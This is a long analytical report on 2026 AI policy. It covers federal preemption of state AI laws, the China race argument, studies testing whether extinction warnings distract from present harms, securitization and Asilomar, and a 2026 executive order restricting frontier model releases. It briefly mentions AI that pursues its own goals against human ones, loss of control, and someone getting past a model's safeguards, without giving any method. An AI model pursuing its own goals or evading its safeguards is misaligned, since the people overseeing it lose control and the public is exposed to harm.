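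Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission, like the president, has no power to override state laws.

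By then Colorado had already scaled back its 2024 AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they and others introduced on 23 July, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect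 children. In exchange, the bill would impose federal requirements in those three areas, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". So politicians can use the race to argue for new rules as well as against them.

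On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws would stay in force if they protected people more than the federal law. That would deny Leading the Future most of what it wanted, because the strictest states could keep their rules. At the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI regulation, and the question now goes to a House with a Democratic majority.

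### What senators heard

Lobbying is most effective when lawmakers stop noticing that an idea came from a lobbyist. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Rachel Leach went through 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and counted ten of sixteen as industry representatives (elsewhere she gives the total number of witnesses as 21). She then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses and senators shared.

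One of the three claims Leach found was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that OpenAI's current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems couldn't do it.

Another argument was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. At a hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause.

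Leach calls the remaining belief "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies are building a technology that carries the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who heads a deepfake-detection company, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". Leach argues that if building AI is patriotic, criticism of the companies starts to look disloyal.

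The study shows that senators and industry witnesses spoke in similar terms, but it is less convincing about who influenced whom. Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after the industry had laid it out. But Coons and Booker both spoke at the first hearing, while Gupta did not testify until the fifth, and Dally used the genie metaphor two hearings after Booker did. Altman and an IBM executive did testify at the first hearing, but the remarks Leach quotes from them are about innovation and small companies, and neither mentions China. Senators may already have had these ideas from the National Security Commission or from years of worry about Chinese technology. Leach also chose representative examples and did not count how often each idea came up, so it is hard to know how dominant they were.

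Blumenthal's belief in inevitability did not stop him from wanting regulation either. Less than two months after he dismissed a pause, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Congress never enacted the proposal, but it was much stricter than the race argument is supposed to allow.

### Would deregulation make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that even if the race is real and winning it matters, that doesn't necessarily justify a country dropping its safety rules. He calls giving up oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

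Abiri disputes the policy's assumption that speed produces a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On this view, a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead gives up permanent protections for a lead that lasts months.

The race argument also assumes that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and points to the car industry, which survived environmental standards and went on to produce Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest evidence, because much of the research he relies on concerns pollution rules, from which we can't learn much about how delaying a model for a month of testing would affect an AI company.

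The last assumption is that the gain in security outweighs the new dangers. According to Abiri, a country without safeguards would soon face cyberattacks and disinformation, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Dangerous capabilities spread between countries much as useful ones do, so a country that deregulates to get ahead also endangers itself and everyone else. If its rival responds by deregulating too, both are less safe and neither is much further ahead.

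He sees signs of this in China too. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every public generative AI service in advance, but it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. These remaining requirements undermine the claim that Chinese companies face no rules.

A believer in the dominance doctrine would answer that a lead of a few months is enough if AI is about to speed up its own development. That is a serious reply, but it also strengthens Abiri's last point. If the leading country is months away from a system it may be unable to control, it has more reason to keep the people who test it.

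### Did the race argument make the difference?

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that if you attach the word China to something, "you can get it done". Supporters of the ten-year moratorium invoked China, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Campaigns against regulation have plainly used the race argument, but it is much harder to find a rule that failed because of it.

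Critics most often cite California's SB 1047. Its opponents invoked competition with China, and that argument may well have persuaded some of the people around Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. But legislators had heard the same argument and passed the bill anyway, and Newsom's stated reasons for the veto concerned its design. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China was no less of a competitor in 2025, so SB 1047's requirements probably mattered more to the veto than the race argument did.

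Republicans had planned to repeal Biden's executive order before DeepSeek released R1, a powerful Chinese model. Their 2024 platform promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump revoked the order on the day R1 was released. When Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right, he was justifying a decision Trump had already taken, so the repeal is not a better example of the race argument being used against regulation.

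Colorado is the most plausible case of the race argument weakening a rule, though the link is indirect. Trump used the race to justify his December order, in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws. The department sued Colorado, and the state rewrote its law. But the state also faced other pressure, since xAI had sued too and Polis had voiced reservations about the original law's effect on the industry when he signed it in 2024.

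Companies also object to state laws because complying with fifty different sets of rules is expensive, which would be true even without competition from China. They usually make both arguments together, as Kelly did, so when a vote goes their way, no one can tell from the vote which argument worked.

The race argument, if it has any effect, probably influences officials more than the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Years of hearing about a race may have reduced Americans' support for regulation, but have not turned them against it. People who saw AI as a high risk were also more likely to support regulation.

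Better evidence would come from private records of the decisions. Emails or meeting notes might show that a governor or senator had already heard the complaints about cost but dropped a rule only after a briefing about China. Researchers could also run an experiment in which state legislators all read the same AI bill and the same estimate of its cost, and half also read that the bill would help China. If that half opposed the bill more often, the difference would measure how much opposition the race argument adds beyond concerns about cost.

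## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The race argument gives legislators a reason to vote against a rule. Many critics say extinction warnings do their damage before any vote, because journalists, legislators and the public spend their time on a future catastrophe and never turn to the harms AI already causes. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms spread quickly after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent", since people who misuse AI are likely to do serious damage long before a rogue system could. In June the editors of the journal Nature went further and accused the people giving the warnings of misdirection. Price (2024),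 in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes them as comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American that year, asking readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". In the magazine Noema, the AI researcher Blake Richards and co-authors wrote that talk of extinction might distract regulators, the public and other researchers.

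The newest version of the argument compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met because they feared that new scientific findings would lead to regulation. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies instead talk about a much greater future harm, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

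Kayser-Bril, of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, is right that it is unusual for companies to warn that their own products are dangerous. But that makes the warnings harder to explain as a business strategy. If playing down danger worked for tobacco companies, an AI company needs a special reason to announce that its product might kill everyone, and one possible reason is that its leaders believe it. Kayser-Bril also treats the pause letter of March 2023 as part of the strategy, because none of the executives who signed it stopped work. But the heads of the three leading companies hadn't signed it, so it is poor evidence of what they were planning.

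In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complained more specifically that the turn towards unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley, because people stop talking about data centres, uncontrolled hacking incidents, mass surveillance and war, Hürriyet Daily News reported. In military technology, she said, "these systems are already used to kill people". Hacking is an exception, since Dario Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as a main reason for his own warning. But he said little about war, and other writers noticed the same gap that month. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and "AI war machines". Two weeks later, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complained that the technology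 world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger between two nuclear powers.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how talk of extinction might make military AI more dangerous as well as less visible. According to the paper, AI laboratories and safety organisations cited an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to justify taking bigger risks elsewhere. They replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, which made it easier for armed forces to adopt AI that would have failed the older tests.

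Extinction talk may not be the reason war gets overlooked, though. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* makes the same complaint about people who write on AI ethics, whose subject is supposed to be present harm. One of its examples is "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that tracks when a target enters a given place, usually the family home, where the army can easily kill him. According to the article, the machine learning behind such systems is much older than ChatGPT and nothing like it. If specialists in present harms also overlook these systems, ending talk of extinction wouldn't necessarily draw attention to them.

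### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the critics' articles into an argument with explicit premises. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
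2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Both are causal claims, so showing that extinction talk and neglect of present harms occur together is not enough to establish them. Swoboda and colleagues therefore asked of each of the four effects whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms.

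Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are also prominent in the debate, but their wealth and power would explain that even without talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives also dominated policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down.

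Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steered discussion towards future risks. As an example of a company responding to a present problem, they cited Google, which took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Their conclusion looks out of date after September 2026, when two company heads took their warnings to the UN Security Council. Their case is stronger on legislation. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, while President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

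They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction, so someone with a limited budget may have to choose between the two. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their examples also don't test the distraction hypothesis directly. The deepfake bills show that politicians acted on present harms, but the hypothesis is that they would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

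Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied differently to the Nature editorial. He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since whoever governs AI will have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. He also argued that the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Managers overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold, and seven people died.

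Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least a million times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Price's limit. Price doesn't claim to know how likely extinction is, but he says that people who want to set the concern aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to keep it on the agenda.

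This is a good answer to anyone who wants the warnings to stop. But a risk that deserves attention can still take it away from something else, and Price agrees that time and money are finite. Some critics already accept most of his point. In AlgorithmWatch's own position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously alongside present ones and ask for more attention to who is responsible for AI. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much attention each kind of risk gets.

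### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the most direct test of the hypothesis. For it, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before each study, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

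Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this combined two questions, so in the second study they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether it would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The third study used all three measures.

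The extinction headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis, however, is about how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability (1 to 5)** | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
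| **Capability (1 to 10)** | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| **Impact (1 to 10)** | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The figures compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read none. The p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. That many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

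Six of the seven numbers are positive, whereas they would be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly statistically significant. Reading about extinction seems to have made participants in that study think AI more capable of causing ordinary harm too.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 appears to contradict the article's title. It is the largest number in the table, and its p-value rounded to zero before the adjustment. But Study 3, which had more participants, found a slight rise. It also asked each participant to rate every statement, whereas Study 2 used only one statement of each kind. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 result, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The fall in Study 2 was therefore probably a fluke, or at least an overestimate. However, Study 3 had no British participants,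 so British readers may have reacted differently.

In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but they thought the impact would be about the same if either happened.

The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make individuals stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about public debate as a whole, because a participant can give every harm the highest rating, while newspapers have limited front-page space, foundations have limited money, and committees have limited time for hearings. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of coverage. By 2024 most participants had probably already heard about AI and extinction, so the studies measured the effect of hearing slightly more about it.

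Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about things closer to political attention, such as the importance of other issues in society and support for AI policies, but they judged the distraction hypothesis only on the three ratings. Whether extinction messages move people to act is a separate question from whether the messages make people worry less about other harms.

### What newspapers and legislators paid attention to

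Extinction is unlikely to have pushed other harms out of the news between 2022 and 2024, because it took up little space there. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, mainly to the economy and from deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. Even fewer, 1.9%, mentioned environmental risks, so people who worry about data centres have some reason to feel ignored.

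Outlets on the right covered existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and the environment in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% for outlets on the left. This pattern may reflect ordinary political differences over the environment more than any effect of extinction talk.

Comparing regions gives a rough test of whether coverage of existential risk displaces coverage of other risks. African outlets covered existential risk least and societal risk most, as the distraction hypothesis would predict. Middle Eastern outlets also fit the hypothesis, since they were among those that covered existential risk most and they covered societal risk less than outlets elsewhere. But European outlets also gave existential risk a lot of coverage (9.0%) and were still above average on societal and legal risks. The comparison can't settle the question because it includes only six regions, which differ in many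 other ways.

The exact percentages should be treated with caution because an AI model, GPT-4o, sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders about the category. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases, and paywalls kept them from reading most of the articles they had identified. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses different categories, which the model sorted more reliably. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common, at 37.3% of articles, followed by malicious use at 31.1%. A category that combines loss of control with ordinary failures, such as unreliable answers, reached 20.0%. The two collections cover the same years and come from the same database, so the second doesn't independently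 confirm the first.

Neither study shows how the warnings changed coverage. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off. They found that journalists wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. This gives part of a baseline, but someone would have to code later articles in the same way to see whether the balance changed.

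Legislators talked much more about AI and jobs during the same years in which extinction became a mainstream subject. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two shows that speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches. The paper doesn't count speeches about extinction, and its data end before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether the increase would have been larger without talk of extinction.

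But politicians can talk about jobs without proposing to protect workers. When they proposed a response, 55.2% of the mentions were about investing in AI and helping people adopt it, 21.8% were about regulation and restriction, and just 2.3% were about compensating workers who lose out. This suggests that optimism about AI may draw more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does. News coverage shows similar optimism. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, which found that most research describes AI coverage as largely positive and focused on economics.

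American federal documents give a more detailed picture. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI, with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those also set out clear measures against it. These are some of the results:

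| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive dynamics, including AI races** | 251 | 41 |
| **Loss of privacy** | 184 | 48 |
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 123 | 40 |
| **Discrimination and misrepresentation** | 87 | 37 |
| **AI pursuing its own goals against human ones** | 38 | 10 |
| **Environmental harm** | 38 | 2 |
| **Inequality and worse jobs** | 36 | 7 |

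AI that pursues its own goals, the risk behind most extinction warnings, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. It appears as often as environmental harm, but officials and legislators wrote clear measures against it five times as often as they did against environmental harm. That comparison supports the critics, though ten documents in six years are too few to dominate the agenda. Competition appears more than six times as often as AI that pursues its own goals. If any part of the companies' warnings is occupying Washington's attention, it is more likely to be the race than extinction.

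Hung and colleagues also found that more of the documents mention national security (415) than any other sector, and that 282 of those 415 discuss in some detail how to govern AI there. Shoker is wrong if she means that the government no longer pays attention to military AI. She may still be right about deaths in war, because a document can discuss military AI at length to help the armed forces buy more of it. The counts include proposals that never became law and leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as anti-discrimination laws.

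There is much less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money and that public interest in the subject, judged by internet searches, had held steady or grown. But those organisations might have received more if some donors hadn't turned to existential risk. A proper test would follow individual funders over time and see whether their grants for present harms fell as their grants for existential risk rose.

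### The European AI Act

Critics' main example of extinction talk distracting lawmakers comes from Europe. Kayser-Bril notes that when the European Commission wrote about the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen "pushed for watering down much of the AI Act", the EU's main law on AI, a few months after the speech.

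In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use the same speech as evidence that extinction talk shapes policy. They add that Yoshua Bengio later chaired one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For their main study, they reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and AI and found that few dealt with infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is evidence of neglect within one academic field, but their claims about governments rest on examples, some of them doubtful. For example, they say that Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, but he dismisses the idea that AI would turn on humanity.

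Von der Leyen clearly took her wording from the statement, so the signers influenced what she said. It is less clear that they influenced the law. Kayser-Bril gives no date or document for the weakening, and there was a reason to weaken the law that had nothing to do with extinction. In late 2023, when the Act was close to agreement, the governments of France, Germany and Italy pressed for companies to regulate their own general-purpose models, partly to protect young AI companies at home.

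Concern about future systems also doesn't seem to have distracted negotiators from present harms when they agreed on the law in December 2023. It led them to add duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, but they kept the law's rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

Critics can point to a better example from November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the rules on hiring, credit and other high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect, so the delay would mean that rules on present harms came after rules on the newer worry, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards weren't ready and European businesses needed lighter burdens to compete.

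## Who decides when AI is treated as an emergency?

While some critics worry that legislators spend too much time on extinction, others worry that legislators will stop being the ones who decide. They argue that once AI is treated as a threat to survival, decisions about it move to technical experts, companies and security officials, who work fast and mostly in private.

The theory behind this worry comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how a society turns an ordinary problem into a security problem. They called this process securitization. Someone with authority, such as a president or a general, says that something people value is in mortal danger and that only extraordinary measures can save it. If the audience accepts this, leaders can set aside rules that normally bind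 them, for example by keeping documents secret, skipping a vote or restricting people's rights.

An attempt to securitize an issue succeeds only if the audience accepts the argument for emergency measures. Buzan and his co-authors didn't require a government to take these measures, as long as the argument had won enough support to make them seem legitimate. They usually saw securitization as a failure of normal politics, though they accepted that it is sometimes necessary. They also left open whether the threat is real, since a government can securitize a real invasion or an imaginary one.

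Anyone who says that companies have securitized AI has to show who declared the threat, who accepted it and which ordinary procedures were set aside. The extinction statement of May 2023, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, was clearly an attempt to securitize AI. It doesn't meet this standard, though, because senators responded with hearings and bills, which are ordinary politics.

### Why not leave it to the experts?

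Some of the earliest criticism came from people who study existential risk. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that their field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines hopes of transforming humanity through technology with the view that enormous future populations outweigh most present concerns. Few people hold these beliefs, but those who do had a large say in which catastrophes counted and what to do about them. Cremer and Kemp also warned that exceptional measures against a catastrophe can themselves be dangerous, and they wanted a much wider range of people to help judge the risks.

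In "AI safety on whose terms?" (Science, July 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks matter or whose values a safe AI should follow. A system's safety depends on its code but also on the people and institutions that use it, over which computer scientists have no special authority.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West support this division of labour with the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr separated the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from the amount of risk a society should accept. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate. He recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people,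 but regulators and elected representatives were free to reject it.

Similarly, Evan Hubinger's expertise may help him estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, but it doesn't qualify him to decide for the rest of humanity whether a 10% chance is worth taking for the sake of new medicines. At present, the companies make that decision for everybody each time they train a more capable model.

Müller and Spielkamp think that focusing on extinction hides this choice because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Preventing it then looks like a technical task, and people stop arguing about what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that company leaders become "humanity's reluctant guardians" as a result. He says they intended this, but he infers their intent from how the extinction story benefits them.

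The critics have trouble showing that such ideas limit what governments do. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone; Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. They found that each manifesto treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its writers' remedy. In the first, for instance, humanity must either build a global "off switch" for AI development or lose control. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to similar assumptions in government policy but admit they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers.

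The paper risks overgeneralizing because it uses only one text for each group. It describes people such as Max Tegmark as favouring rule by experts and sidelining democratic debate. But Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

### Asilomar, 1975

Molecular biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria could escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, and they largely did.

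In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could resume. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so the participants mainly discussed whether an altered microbe could get out of a laboratory and make people ill. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need stronger physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

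Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study science and democracy, criticised this model in "CRISPR Democracy" (2015), written with Krishanu Saha. They argued that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem as one that scientists could solve, which left little room to ask whether people should alter living things at all, or who would own the results. Those questions resurfaced later in disputes over crops and patents. Hurlbut also objects to the common idea that law lags behind science. He argues that if society's job is to catch up, scientists get to announce what has changed and which changes need a response.

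Berg defended the meeting in Nature in 2008. He argued that researchers had carried out countless experiments since 1975 without a reported incident, and that the organisers had narrowed the agenda because four days were too few to cover everything. Biologists in 1975 could also probably have settled little about altering human genes, because nobody yet knew how to do it.

The Asilomar conference didn't keep the public out of decisions about recombinant DNA research for long. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for this research. The council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments while a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, looked into them. The board questioned scientists for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with more precautions than the federal guidelines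 required. It could improve on those guidelines partly because they were public. The city made the board's recommendations law in February 1977.

Berg himself doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar. He wrote that most of the scientists in 1975 worked at public institutions and could speak without worrying about an employer's commercial interests. Most frontier AI researchers, by contrast, work for companies.

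### The June 2026 order

The American government came closest to treating AI as an emergency in 2026. Before this shift, the Trump administration had mostly tried to stop governments from regulating AI. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article by binarybreakaway (2026), traces the shift to April, when Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability. PYMNTS also attributes the shift to powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

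President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version in private, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump told officials to design this framework "with AI developers" and gave legislators, independent scientists and the public no role in designing it. He made participation voluntary and wrote that this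 part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the trusted partners. The public might therefore wait much longer than the 30 days often described as a review before public release, or never get the model.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, but said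 the demonstration it saw found only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls of this kind.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first give its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this shouldn't become the "long-term default". The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June after the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Fable model became available again the next day.

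By then, even opponents of heavy regulation were calling this a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a de facto approval regime. The Center for American Progress, on the left, describes it the same way in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### A framework nobody may read

White House officials finished the AI framework around 1 August. Three days later they told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The tests and the threshold for covered models were classified, but an official said the framework itself wasn't, and that the government just didn't want to "broadcast" it to everyone.

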